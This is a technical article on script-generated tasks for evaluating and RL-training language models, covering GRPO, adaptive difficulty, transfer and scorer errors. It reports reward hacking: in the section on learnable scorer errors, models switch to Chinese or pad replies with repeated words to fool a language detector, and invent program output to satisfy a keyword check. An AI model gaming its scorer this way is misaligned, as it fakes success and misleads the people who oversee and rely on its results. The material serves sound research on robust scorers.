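| At what length does the model start to lose track? | Script | It can change the length and keep the rules the same |
| Does the model depend on familiar numbers? | Template made from a hand-written problem | It can keep the problem and change the values |
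| Does the model know the law on a certain subject? | Questions written by experts | The answers come from sources and judgement, not from a rule |
| Would a team accept the model's work? | Real tasks graded by people | Automatic tests miss faults that matter to the team |
| Why does the model fail at a real task? | Several scripts, one for each suspected skill | Each can isolate a possible cause |

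Often the best plan combines more than one kind of test. Suppose a company wants a model to manage a stockroom. It could start by having experienced staff grade the model's work on 50 real jobs. If the model often sends the wrong part, the company could generate tasks with one script that varies the number of bins and another that varies how often parts move. If accuracy falls only as parts move more often, the company could have the model check a written inventory after each move, then rerun some of the real jobs to see whether this helps there too.

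A company can collect real tasks as a by-product of ordinary work. Before starting a job, an engineer saves a copy of the project and writes down what the job should achieve. Afterwards, a language model helps turn the note into full instructions for an agent. Because the engineer has just done the job, they can judge the agent's attempt much faster than someone new to it.

People can also grade a sample to correct an automatic score. If a share P of submissions passes the automatic tests, the share that people would accept is about

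> P × a + (1 − P) × b

where a is the share of reviewed passes that people accept, and b is the share of reviewed failures that they accept. Suppose 40% of 1,000 submissions pass. Reviewers look at 50 random passes and accept 35 of them, or 70%. They also look at 40 random failures and accept two, or 5%, perhaps because the tests demanded a particular function name. The estimate is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 31%, and it takes 90 human reviews instead of 1,000. The company should repeat the review for each new model, because a and b can change when a model produces different kinds of mistakes.

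## Using the same generators as training environments

A generator built for tests can also be used as a training environment without new parts, but good training environments and good tests have different requirements.

### One training step

With the box-swap script, one step goes like this:

1. The training program picks a generator, a difficulty setting and a fresh seed, and gets an item. Suppose the answer is box 4.
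2. The model writes several replies, often 8 or 16. They differ because the program picks each token at random, using the probabilities that the model assigns.
3. The scorer marks every reply. Suppose two of eight are right.
4. The program compares each mark with the rest of the group and calculates an *advantage*, which is positive for replies that did better than average.
5. It changes the weights to make the tokens of replies with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens of the others less likely.

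In practice the program does this for many items at once, then repeats the process with the updated model.

A widely used algorithm for the last two steps is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. If r_i is the mark of reply i, its advantage is

> A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. With two right replies out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right reply gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one reply is right, it gets +2.65 and the others −0.38, so a rare success has a large effect.

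Every token in a reply gets the same advantage. If a reply loses track of the key and then names box 4 by luck, training strengthens the faulty steps as well as the answer. Over many items, training should favor sound reasoning because it succeeds more often, but with only four boxes, many replies will be correct by luck.

Yang and colleagues train on TRON's visual puzzles with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that limits how much one batch of replies can change the model. Under their settings, a token in a good reply stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 28%, and a token in a bad reply stops contributing once its probability has fallen by 20%.

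### When every reply gets the same mark

If all eight replies are right, or all eight are wrong, every mark equals the mean and every advantage is zero, which is why the model learns nothing from such an item. If each reply has probability p of being right, the chance that a group of n replies contains both right and wrong ones is

> 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

| Chance that a reply is right | Mixed group, 8 replies | Mixed group, 16 replies |
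|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 25% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% |

At a pass rate of 1%, the program needs about 13 items, or just over 100 replies, to get one useful group of eight. Larger groups don't help much, because groups of 16 reduce the number of items to about 7 but still take over 100 replies. Using easier items reduces the number of replies much more.

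The pass rate in this formula is for a single item. If a model averages 50% on a task because it always solves half the items and never solves the others, no group will be mixed.

Partial credit makes identical marks less common. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, generate business simulations in which an agent might have to order stock for a shop over many days. They draw and solve the underlying mathematical problem first, and then have a language model turn it into a setting with software tools. The score is

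> r = (u − u₀) / (u\* − u₀)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here u is what the agent achieved, u₀ is the result of a simple default strategy, and u\* is the best possible result. If the default earns $100 and the best plan $200, attempts that earn $150 and $160 score 0.5 and 0.6. GRPO can learn from the difference even though neither attempt is optimal. But attempts that do no better than the default all score 0, so an environment that is much too hard still gives no signal.

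### Difficulty that follows the model

As a model improves, items that once produced a mix of successes and failures become too easy. Developers can then change a generator's settings to produce harder items, which they can't do with a fixed set.

Stojanovski and colleagues tested whether a model learns better when the problems get harder as it improves, using a Reasoning Gym task that involves spelling words backwards. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, starting with three-letter words and moving to longer ones whenever its performance exceeded 70% over 20 training steps. A second copy trained on words of all lengths from the start. On 500 new words of mixed lengths, the first copy improved faster and ended with a higher score, even on the longest words. The experiment covered only one easy task and one small model.

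*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) builds the same idea into 400 hand-written environments. Each environment has numbered difficulty levels, and a higher level might mean a longer list to sort. Training begins at level 0. When the model has made enough attempts at the highest open level and got at least 90% right, the next level opens. Items are drawn at random from a window of recently opened levels, so the easiest ones eventually drop out. Each environment keeps its own window because difficulty levels aren't comparable across tasks such as sorting and Sudoku.

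They measured the *effective prompt ratio*, the share of items whose replies don't all get the same mark. In separate tests on sorting and multiplication, they compared the moving window with three fixed ranges of difficulty. With levels 0 to 1, the ratio eventually fell to zero because the model had mastered every item. With levels 0 to 20 or 0 to 100, it stayed above zero but well below the ratio for the moving window, since many items were too hard.

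They then trained four models on 256 environments at once. After 400 steps, the highest open level ranged from 0 to 12, depending on the environment. Training with a fixed range of 0 to 20 gave worse results in every case. The fixed range was a fairly weak baseline, since more than a third of its levels were higher than any the adaptive runs reached. But a narrower range would not have suited every environment, and tuning hundreds of ranges by hand would be impractical.

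A lower threshold wastes fewer replies because more groups are mixed, but the model moves on before it has fully learned the level. At 70% accuracy, 94% of groups of eight would be mixed, compared with only 57% at 90%.

A difficulty setting is useful for this only if it makes items harder. Yang and colleagues checked this for TRON before training. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 72.8% of items at level 0, 59.9% at level 3, 48.0% at level 6 and 41.3% at level 9. These are averages over all 520 generators, and individual generators may not get steadily harder. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* chains generators together and uses the number of links as the difficulty setting. Training on chains of moderate length transferred best to other tasks.

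Developers who don't adjust difficulty during training usually filter items beforehand. In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) used stronger and weaker models to set the difficulty limits for each logic task. The hardest allowed setting was the last one at which DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini could solve an item at least once in ten attempts. At the easiest setting, ordinary chat models passed no more than half the time. A 7-billion-parameter model still scored zero on eight of the 35 tasks after training, so they removed those tasks from its training set. One of the eight was Minesweeper, whose stored answers can omit mines, which may partly explain the model's score on that task.

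*LoGRA* (2026) describes a simpler filter for a 27-billion-parameter model. It keeps eight of 89 Reasoning Gym tasks, all with average scores of roughly 0.25 to 0.60, and leaves out tasks the model failed mainly because of cut-off replies or bad formatting. The eight include rectangle counting and Go puzzles, and Sileo and colleagues found defects in both. Those defects may be part of why the filter selected them. If some of a task's stored answers are wrong, a capable model will get a middling score on it, and the task will pass a filter for medium difficulty.

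### Transfer from small training runs

Models nearly always improve on the tasks they practise. Developers care more about *transfer*, which is improvement on other tasks.

Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems, Qwen for 600 steps and Llama for 800. They then tested them on two sets of hand-written mathematics problems:

| Model | MATH before | MATH after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
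|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 48.5 | 58.2 | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 45.1 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 77.6 |

The standard errors are about 0.7 points on MATH and 1.2 on GSM8K, so only Qwen's gain on MATH is clearly larger than chance. Some of that gain could come from learning the expected answer format. The MATH prompts included no worked examples to show this format, while the GSM8K prompts included eight. But Llama gained very little on the same tests, so the benefit depends on the model as well as the training tasks.

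Stojanovski and colleagues also trained Qwen on one category of Reasoning Gym and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%, while training on games slightly lowered its score on visual pattern puzzles, from 6.5% to 4.3%. The model solves nearly half of MATH, so its very low starting score in geometry may partly reflect the form of its answers, and the geometry gain may overstate transfer.

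In another experiment, the researchers held back one task from each category and trained on the rest. The score on the held-back game rose from 0% to 3.3%, which they describe as a new capability. With three runs of 50 problems each, 3.3% is five correct answers out of 150.

For SynLogic, Liu and colleagues started from base models, which have had no training in following instructions. After training only on logic puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 64.6% to 71.8% on a 500-problem version of MATH. The instruction-following version of the same model scored 76.4% without training on the puzzles. A good part of the gain may therefore come from learning to follow instructions, which other training would also have taught.

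Their experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model is more convincing because both versions learned to follow the answer format. One trained on mathematics and code and the other on the same subjects plus SynLogic, for the same number of steps:

| Benchmark | Mathematics and code | With SynLogic added |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (varied reasoning) | 18.5 | 28.6 |
| KOR-Bench (puzzles with unfamiliar rules) | 58.6 | 65.0 |
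| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.2 | 57.5 |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 34.5 | 35.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.5 | 40.7 |

The largest gain is on a benchmark that inspired some of the SynLogic tasks. The science test is least like logic puzzles, but it has only 198 questions, so a gain of 2.3 points is between four and five questions and could easily be chance. Still, none of the other scores fell, even though the puzzles took up part of the training.

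TRON gives broader evidence. Yang and colleagues trained three image-reading models of 4 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on ten outside benchmarks. The models' average scores rose from 52.6 to 55.2, 40.9 to 43.4 and 63.4 to 66.5. Each model improved on every benchmark, and this consistency is better evidence than the size of any single gain, since some gains were only a fraction of a point.

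They also trained five specialists, each on one group of generators. The mathematics specialist's score on a set of mazes rose from 36.7% to 56.7%, slightly above the spatial specialist's 53.3%. They suggest that the mathematics specialist learned multi-step reasoning that also helps with mazes. But these percentages fit 11, 17 and 16 correct answers out of 30, so the two specialists differ by one maze.

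The mathematics specialist got worse on MathVerse, a geometry benchmark, while the specialist trained on charts and diagrams did best of the five. MathVerse has five versions of each problem, and three of them remove the written description, so a model has to read the figure. The diagram generators train this skill. On a set of visual puzzles, all five specialists scored below the untrained model, but the model trained on all 520 generators scored above it.

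Zeng and colleagues found a similar benefit from variety when they trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. All four models scored higher when trained on more environments, even though a single environment can generate endless items. The pattern was less regular in work on ReSyn by He and colleagues, where 25 scripts gave better results than 100.

Zeng and colleagues used all 400 environments to continue training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original data. Its average score on six benchmarks rose by 3.37 points after about 1,100 GPU-hours, compared with 0.49 points after 3,600 GPU-hours of further training on the original data. The new environments helped, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from adaptive difficulty, because any new data might have helped at that point.

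Games can also be useful training tasks. *GlyphBench* (2026) compares training on 100 game tasks, 100 mathematics problems and 100 programming problems, testing on 3,100 Reasoning Gym items. The model scored 56.0% before this training. Training on programming raised its score to 59.0%, mathematics to 62.3% and games to 63.5%. The gap between games and mathematics is small, and the comparison probably favours games, because each game can produce new situations while a mathematics problem stays the same.

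### Larger models

Developers of large models also train on generated tasks, but they usually mix in so much other material that nobody can tell what the generated tasks contributed. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a mix that included about 53,000 items from 41 logic tasks, along with mathematics, programming and software repairs. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists 21 environments, including puzzles. Training on all of them together gave stable gains, while training on a single environment led to severe regressions on other benchmarks. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one run across all available environments, with 16 replies per item.

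Shen and colleagues ran a clearer, larger test of generated tasks. They produced 3,300 of their business simulations for a few cents each and trained a 35-billion-parameter model on three kinds. The model's average score across five kinds of simulation rose from 0.204 to 0.815. It also improved on eight kinds it hadn't trained on. In a separate year-long simulation of an online shop, it finished with 3.4 times as much money as before training.

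The average gain was 2.84 points on ten parts of an outside benchmark for using software tools, compared with 61 points on the simulations. Gandhi and colleagues saw a similar gap with their terminal tasks. The smaller gain is still useful, especially given the low cost. Before training, the model did far better when the simulation problems were presented as written questions with all the numbers supplied, so much of what it learned was probably how to gather information and act on it, rather than how to solve the underlying mathematics.

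### Learning from the stored answers

Generators can also supply examples for supervised training on the stored answers, which is the main purpose of Reasoning Core. In this kind of training, the model doesn't have to write 8 or 16 replies to each item, so the same amount of computation covers many more items.

Sileo and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter base model. They replaced 20% of its ordinary training text with items from Reasoning Core and repeated the experiment with five seeds. These are the average scores after 2,400 updates:

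| Test | Ordinary text only | With Reasoning Core | With Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about a passage, often with arithmetic) | 33.1 | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 46.8 | 47.8 | 46.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 50.7 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| Held-out BIG-Bench Hard tasks | 43.6 | 45.3 | 40.7 |

The gain on DROP is large compared with the variation between seeds, which was about one point. The other gains are small. DROP questions have short answers, and training on Reasoning Core also rewards short answers, so format could explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Sileo and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted long, conversational answers, and that improved slightly.

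Sileo and colleagues expected worked solutions to help models learn tasks such as finding a route through a graph. The solutions listed every step of a correct algorithm. Models trained on them did consistently worse than models trained on the answers alone, even with equal training budgets and with shorter versions of the steps. The steps a program records may be a poor example of how to reason about a route, and Sileo and colleagues don't conclude that explanations are harmful in general.

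A 360-million-parameter model was trained separately on each of 95 Reasoning Gym tasks. Transfer was best from tasks on which the model ended with a middling score. Tasks it had almost completely mastered transferred no better, perhaps because many of them have only a few possible answers. Tasks on which it made little progress generally transferred poorly too.

A task's value also depends on the model. When Sileo and colleagues ranked the Reasoning Gym tasks by how much they helped each model, the rankings for two models from the same family matched on 88% of task pairs. Rankings for models from different families matched on about 70%, compared with 50% expected by chance. A developer therefore can't assume that a generator that helped one model will help another.

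Sileo and colleagues also ran one reinforcement learning comparison, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The version trained on Reasoning Core finished at 38.6% on the held-out BIG-Bench Hard tasks, against 23.1% for the version trained on Reasoning Gym. But each version had only one run, and the Reasoning Gym run left the model worse at general knowledge than it was before training, which suggests that something went wrong in that run. They call the gap "illustrative only" and conclude just that their library can support this kind of training.

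### How the requirements differ from a test's

A generator built for testing often needs changes before it is good for training:

| | Testing | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Often hundreds, the same ones for every model | Tens of thousands or more, each used only a few times |
| Difficulty | Settings stay fixed, so that scores are comparable | Settings rise with the model, so that groups stay mixed |
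| Variety | Enough to cover the named skill | As wide as possible, to encourage transfer |
| Random marking errors | Distort the score | Weaken the signal but largely average out |

*LoGRA* describes a run with 38,948 training items and 193 test items from the same eight tasks. The generators produced 40,000 candidates, some of which were removed because they were duplicates or overlapped with the test items.

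In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, staff of Mechanize, which sells both tests and training environments, say that AI laboratories buy cheaper training environments in very large quantities but pay more per item for tests because they want less noise there. Ege Erdil, the company's chief technology officer, adds that a training run may use a task only a couple of times. A laboratory will run a trusted test on hundreds of unreleased versions of a model, often dozens of times per item, so he thinks saving money on test items makes little sense. The argument is plausible, but Mechanize benefits if customers believe it.

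Training can tolerate some random scoring errors. If a scorer reverses one mark in ten at random, right replies average 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, so training still usually pushes the model towards right replies. Errors that consistently favour one kind of wrong reply are much more dangerous, because training teaches the model to produce that kind of reply.

Even random scoring errors matter more as a model improves. If a model gets 95% of its replies right and the scorer reverses 5% of the marks, half of the replies marked wrong are actually right. If all eight replies in a group are right but the scorer rejects one, that reply gets an advantage of −2.65, the largest in magnitude in the group.

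This may be why the standard in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is much stricter. Reflection trained Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters, for four weeks on more than 100 million attempts at tasks. It gathered several million tasks from public collections, vendors and its own generation pipelines, then kept nearly one million. Tasks had to have "zero noise in their rewards" and be neither so hard that the model nearly always failed nor so easy that it nearly always succeeded. Reflection also removed mathematics and science questions with answers that are easy to guess, such as yes or no, or a common value like 0 or 1. Many script-generated tasks have answers of this kind.

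Training problems became easier for Beam during the run. It could reliably solve about 10% of its competitive programming problems at the start and about 70% by the end. Reflection also generated web-search questions by having AI agents start from a Wikipedia article and add clues that lead to it. These questions were useful early in development but "largely too easy" by the end of training. Because they came from agents rather than short scripts, making them harder would mean having the agents build new ones instead of raising a setting.

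## How scorer errors and reuse damage training and evaluation

A scorer can accept a wrong reply (a *false positive*) or reject a correct one (a *false negative*). On a test, each mistake changes the result for one item. In training, it also changes the model, which becomes more likely to write replies like those that earned marks. If the wrongly accepted replies share a feature, such as a stock phrase, that feature can become more common in later batches.

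Suppose a model answers box-swap items in three ways. In 88% of its replies it tracks the boxes hastily, in 10% it tracks them carefully, and in 2% it names every box instead of choosing one. One scorer makes random errors, accepting 90% of correct replies and 20% of wrong ones. Another scorer marks everything correctly except replies that name every box, which it always accepts. These are the average marks:

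| Way of answering | Truly correct | Random errors | One loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful tracking | 80% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Hasty tracking | 40% | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Naming every box | 0% | 0.20 | 1.00 |

For testing, the scorer with the loophole is better. The model's true accuracy is 43%, and this scorer reports 45%, while the one with random errors reports 50%. For training, it is much worse. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the share of each way of answering by its average mark, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The model's true accuracy changes like this:

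| Round | Perfect scorer | Random errors | One loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 5 | 71% | 61% | 48% |
| 10 | 80% | 77% | 28% |
| 20 | 80% | 80% | 4% |

Random errors slow learning, but careful tracking still earns the highest average mark, so the model still learns it in the end. With the loophole, accuracy rises at first, then falls as the model names every box more and more often, so an early check would miss the problem.

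### When the errors are random

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a scorer's random errors in one number:

> J = TPR − FPR

TPR is the share of correct replies that the scorer accepts, and FPR is the share of wrong replies that it accepts. The scorer with random errors above has J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. In GRPO, the average advantage of a correct reply exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the marks. If p is the share of wrong replies, the simplest version of their model gives

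> dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the speed of learning. Only J can be negative, so its sign decides the direction. Wrong replies die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero. At exactly zero, training has no systematic effect.

Researchers tested the effect of scorer errors by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and reversing some of the marks at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

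| J | Wrong replies accepted | Correct replies rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results match the predicted directions. The theory also predicts that noisy runs with a positive J eventually catch up with the clean run, but they were still behind when the experiment stopped after 1,410 steps.

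The two runs with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives, which the formula can explain. At 12.8% accuracy, a scorer that rejects most correct replies gives almost every reply a zero, so σ is small and each rare pass gets a large advantage. J/σ is then about 1.6, compared with 0.7 for the scorer that accepts most wrong replies.

Even when scoring errors are random, J does not fully predict their effect on training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), an October survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that reversed the marks for a fixed share of questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, close to its 75.9% with correct marks. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J was higher, at 0.4.

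### When a model can learn the error

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied *systematic* errors, which depend on some feature of the reply. They used a Reasoning Gym generator that produces sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can mark these perfectly, they could plant errors in the scorer and still measure the model's true accuracy. They trained two models on new problems at every step. With the correct scorer, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

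Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, as random errors did. In an extreme case, the scorer rejected every reply in English. One of the two models learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to add repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the sums.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the scorer accepted answers that were close but wrong, accuracy rose and then stalled. By about step 50, the scorer was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so scores varied too little for the model to learn much from them.

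Another version of the scorer accepted any reply that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its replies with it and then mostly worked through the sum properly. With "python", the model wrote code, invented the output and gave that as the answer. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the correct scorer.

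To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured whether replies with a feature t are truly better or worse than average:

> C(t) = mean true advantage of the replies that contain t

A feature that was common before training caused a plateau if C was positive and a collapse if it was negative. Rare features with a negative C usually became rarer and did no harm. The three-way example above is more pessimistic because it assumes training always finds the loophole, however rare it is.

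The scorer's starting error rate poorly predicted how well the trained models did. In one test, the scorer accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the trained models did worse than when it accepted near misses on both sides, probably because they learned to aim too high or too low.

### Defects in working scorers

The defects that people find in working scorers fall into a few kinds:

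| Defect | Usual effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the wrong part of the reply | Accepts wrong replies | A correct number in the working counts as the final answer |
| Checks only part of the request | Accepts wrong replies | The payment request exists, but so does a duplicate |
| Compares too loosely | Accepts wrong replies | 10,001 passes for 10,000 |
| Compares too strictly | Rejects correct replies | A full stop after the answer makes it fail |
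| Crashes or times out | Rejects correct replies | The program can't read an answer written as a set |

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a scorer's errors are wrong acceptances or wrong rejections depends mainly on what it checks and who built it. Programs that compare a reply with a stored answer mostly err by rejecting correct replies. In mathematics, at least 99% of the replies they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct replies. Software tests and language-model judges more often err by accepting incorrect replies.

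Scorers for the same task can also differ greatly. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct mathematical answers in equivalent forms and submitted them to four scorers. The strictest scorer accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. For one scorer, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Another allowed an error of 0.01%, so when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one. A generator's difficulty setting could easily produce numbers that large, which would make the scorer more lenient as the task got harder.

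### Leaky and stricter tests compared

Unlike Egashira and colleagues, who studied planted errors, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of errors already present in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. A later project added about a hundred tests per task. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the added ones. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds and had settled on the main analysis before seeing any results.

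The copies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward but did only 0.20 points worse on new tasks, with a 90% range from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. The leaky tests therefore inflated the training reward but had little or no measurable effect on ability. Training added only about 2 to 3 points in total, though, so a loss of 0.7 points would still matter.

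Zhang also sorted all 2,821 replies that passed the original tests but failed the added ones, using written rules that a person had reviewed and signed. Of these replies, 1,342 (47.6%) contained wrong code. Many of the others failed for reasons unrelated to the model, such as an added test that rejected correct code. The share of false positives stayed roughly flat during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. Training seems to have preserved these errors without teaching new ones.

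These results are consistent with those of Egashira and colleagues if what matters is whether a single habit is rewarded on every task. A wrong program that passes one task's three weak tests doesn't help on the next task, whereas opening with "Certainly" worked on every arithmetic problem. A script-generated family uses the same scorer for all its items, so its false positives are probably more like the planted errors than the MBPP ones. Zhang's models were also small, and the main runs lasted only 400 steps.

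### Remedies and their limits

Developers can test a scorer before training by submitting deliberately wrong replies. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) did this with scorers for mathematics, software commands and code. A deliberately buggy mathematics scorer accepted 83% of the wrong replies. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly reduced it to zero. Ray designed the bugs, the wrong replies and the stricter scorers together, so the zero rate applies only to those kinds of mistake. The study trained no language models, but simple search programs quickly exploited the buggy scorers.

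Ray also tried existing software. One mathematics scorer accepted 10 of 60 wrong replies and another accepted none. Both accepted all 40 correct ones. A scorer for software commands rejected all 80 wrong replies, but only because it couldn't read any of them. Tests like those in *UI-Mate*, which include correct results that the scorer must accept, would expose this problem. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had language models write scorers and requested a new version if a scorer crashed or accepted a result known to be wrong. The remaining errors were mainly rejections of correct work.

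A small audit before training can show which tasks to check first. Zhang drew 16 replies per task from the untrained model, took those that passed the original tests, and calculated what share of them failed the added tests. That share predicted which tasks would produce the most false positives in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But the audit requires a stricter scorer for comparison.

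If a scorer crashes, giving no marks is safer than giving full marks, because full marks could teach a model to cause crashes. But any correct answer that crashes the scorer is then marked wrong. One of the scorers in Xin's study gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten correct answers, including every answer in set notation. If a generator's answers were all sets, no reply would earn a mark with this scorer, and the model would learn nothing from those tasks. Counting crashes separately, as Sileo and colleagues do, would reveal this problem.

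Requiring replies to pass a second, independent scorer can reduce the number of wrong replies accepted. If each scorer accepts 10% of wrong replies and their errors are unrelated, only 1% will pass both. If both use the same faulty code to find the answer, the figure could stay at 10%. Several language-model judges may also add less independence than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine judges were worth about two independent votes.

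A second scorer is more useful if it looks at different evidence from the first. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, made small changes to correct runs of software tasks, then inspected the saved data separately from the official scorer. In one task, an agent had to request money from several coworkers, and the official scorer accepted a run that sent one request twice. In the two affected task families, an added check on the number of new records rejected all six duplicates and still accepted every correct run. But the second check compared only how much data had changed, so it could have missed a wrong value.

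A trusted scorer may be too slow to use on every reply. Egashira and colleagues used theirs only on some training steps. Using it every ten steps prevented most of the harm in the plateau cases, but they had to use it every second step to prevent the collapse. In most cases the model kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

**Human reading of high-reward replies.** People can notice a pattern that nobody thought to test for, such as hundreds of replies with the same opening. They should read samples throughout training, because a loophole may be rare at the start. But a single reply can be hard to judge. In an early sample from Zhang's audit, closer inspection overturned 6 of 20 "wrong" labels. As the rules improved, the estimated share of wrong code in the full set fell from 68.8% to 47.6%.

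### How training uses up a test

Training on a generator makes its scores harder to interpret, even if the test uses only new seeds. A test that uses the same scorer has the same loophole. In the three-way example, the scorer with the loophole would report 99% after 20 rounds, when the true accuracy is 4%.

Even with a perfect scorer, a model that practices on tasks from one script learns the wording, answer format and tricks that suit that script. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) described a similar problem in ordinary benchmarks in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They use "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge of a test when preparing a model, which is legitimate and doesn't require any test item to leak. Newer models seemed to score higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, for the same amount of training computation, but old and new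 models followed the same trend after the researchers adjusted for practice on the task.

One remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended this approach to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They still recommend ordinary testing, without the added training, to measure how well a model works as it is.

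Suitable practice data can be hard to find, so Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, let models practise on the test questions. Each model trained first on one question with its answer, then on the rest without their answers, using its own most common answer to each question as the reference. Before this practice, several models that developers had trained for mathematics led their shared base model by about 27 points on average. Afterwards, this lead nearly vanished. One group, trained on the output of a much stronger model, kept an advantage.

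They also let models practise on half of a test and tested them on the other half, where scores were nearly as high. Because the benefit carried over to new questions of the same kind, new seeds don't remove the effect of practice. The conclusion about reasoning is less certain. According to Gupta and Joshi, the base model could reconstruct over half of the problems in one of these tests when given 60% of each, so it had probably seen them before. Practice may have helped it use what it remembered.

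Because a generator can supply separate items for practice and testing, evaluators can easily give every model the same practice before testing it. This allows a fair comparison between a model that has already trained on the generator's items and one that hasn't, although it measures their performance after practice rather than before.

### What to hold out

A *held-out generator* is one that developers keep out of training so that they can still use it for testing. It is one of several ways to separate training from testing. Suppose a model has trained on box-swap items with up to 8 boxes and 10 swaps:

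| What is new in the test | Example | What a high score shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the seed | 6 boxes, 8 swaps | The model hasn't just memorised items | Whether it can track anything outside this script |
| The difficulty level | 8 boxes, 40 swaps | Its method works beyond the range it practised | Whether it depends on the script's wording and rules |
| The generator | Items from the dial script | It can track changes in a form it hasn't practised | Whether it can track changes in real work |
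| The skill | Sudoku | It has an ability that the training didn't target | Whether the training caused it |

In every row, developers need the score from before training to tell how much the training helped. A low score means something different in each row. On new seeds, it suggests that the model has memorised items or hasn't learned the task. At a higher difficulty, it may only mean that small errors build up over a longer problem. On a held-out skill, it is no evidence that the model is bad at tracking.

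*Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) used a collection of narrow tests to train a model that classifies opinions as positive or negative, holding out progressively larger parts of the collection. Without this training, the model scored 72.9%. With it, the model scored 90.3% on the kinds of test it had practised, 86.6% on unseen functions, 81.0% on unseen classes of function and 66.0% on unseen types of test. The same training therefore appears to raise the score by about 17 points or lower it by about 7, depending on what is held out.

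If a language model wrote 400 generator scripts, the training set may contain a near-copy of the test script, so excluding the test script's file doesn't ensure that it is held out. Developers should group similar scripts before dividing them into training and test sets, and check whether the two sets share prompt templates or scoring code.

Scores on held-out generators also become less reliable when developers use them to make decisions. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a model, each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, and the developer keeps the version with the highest score. That score will be nearly 4 points too high on average. New seeds for a final test remove this part of the error, but not the bias from choosing training data and settings that suit those particular generators. To avoid that bias, the developer needs a few generators that nobody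 has used during development.
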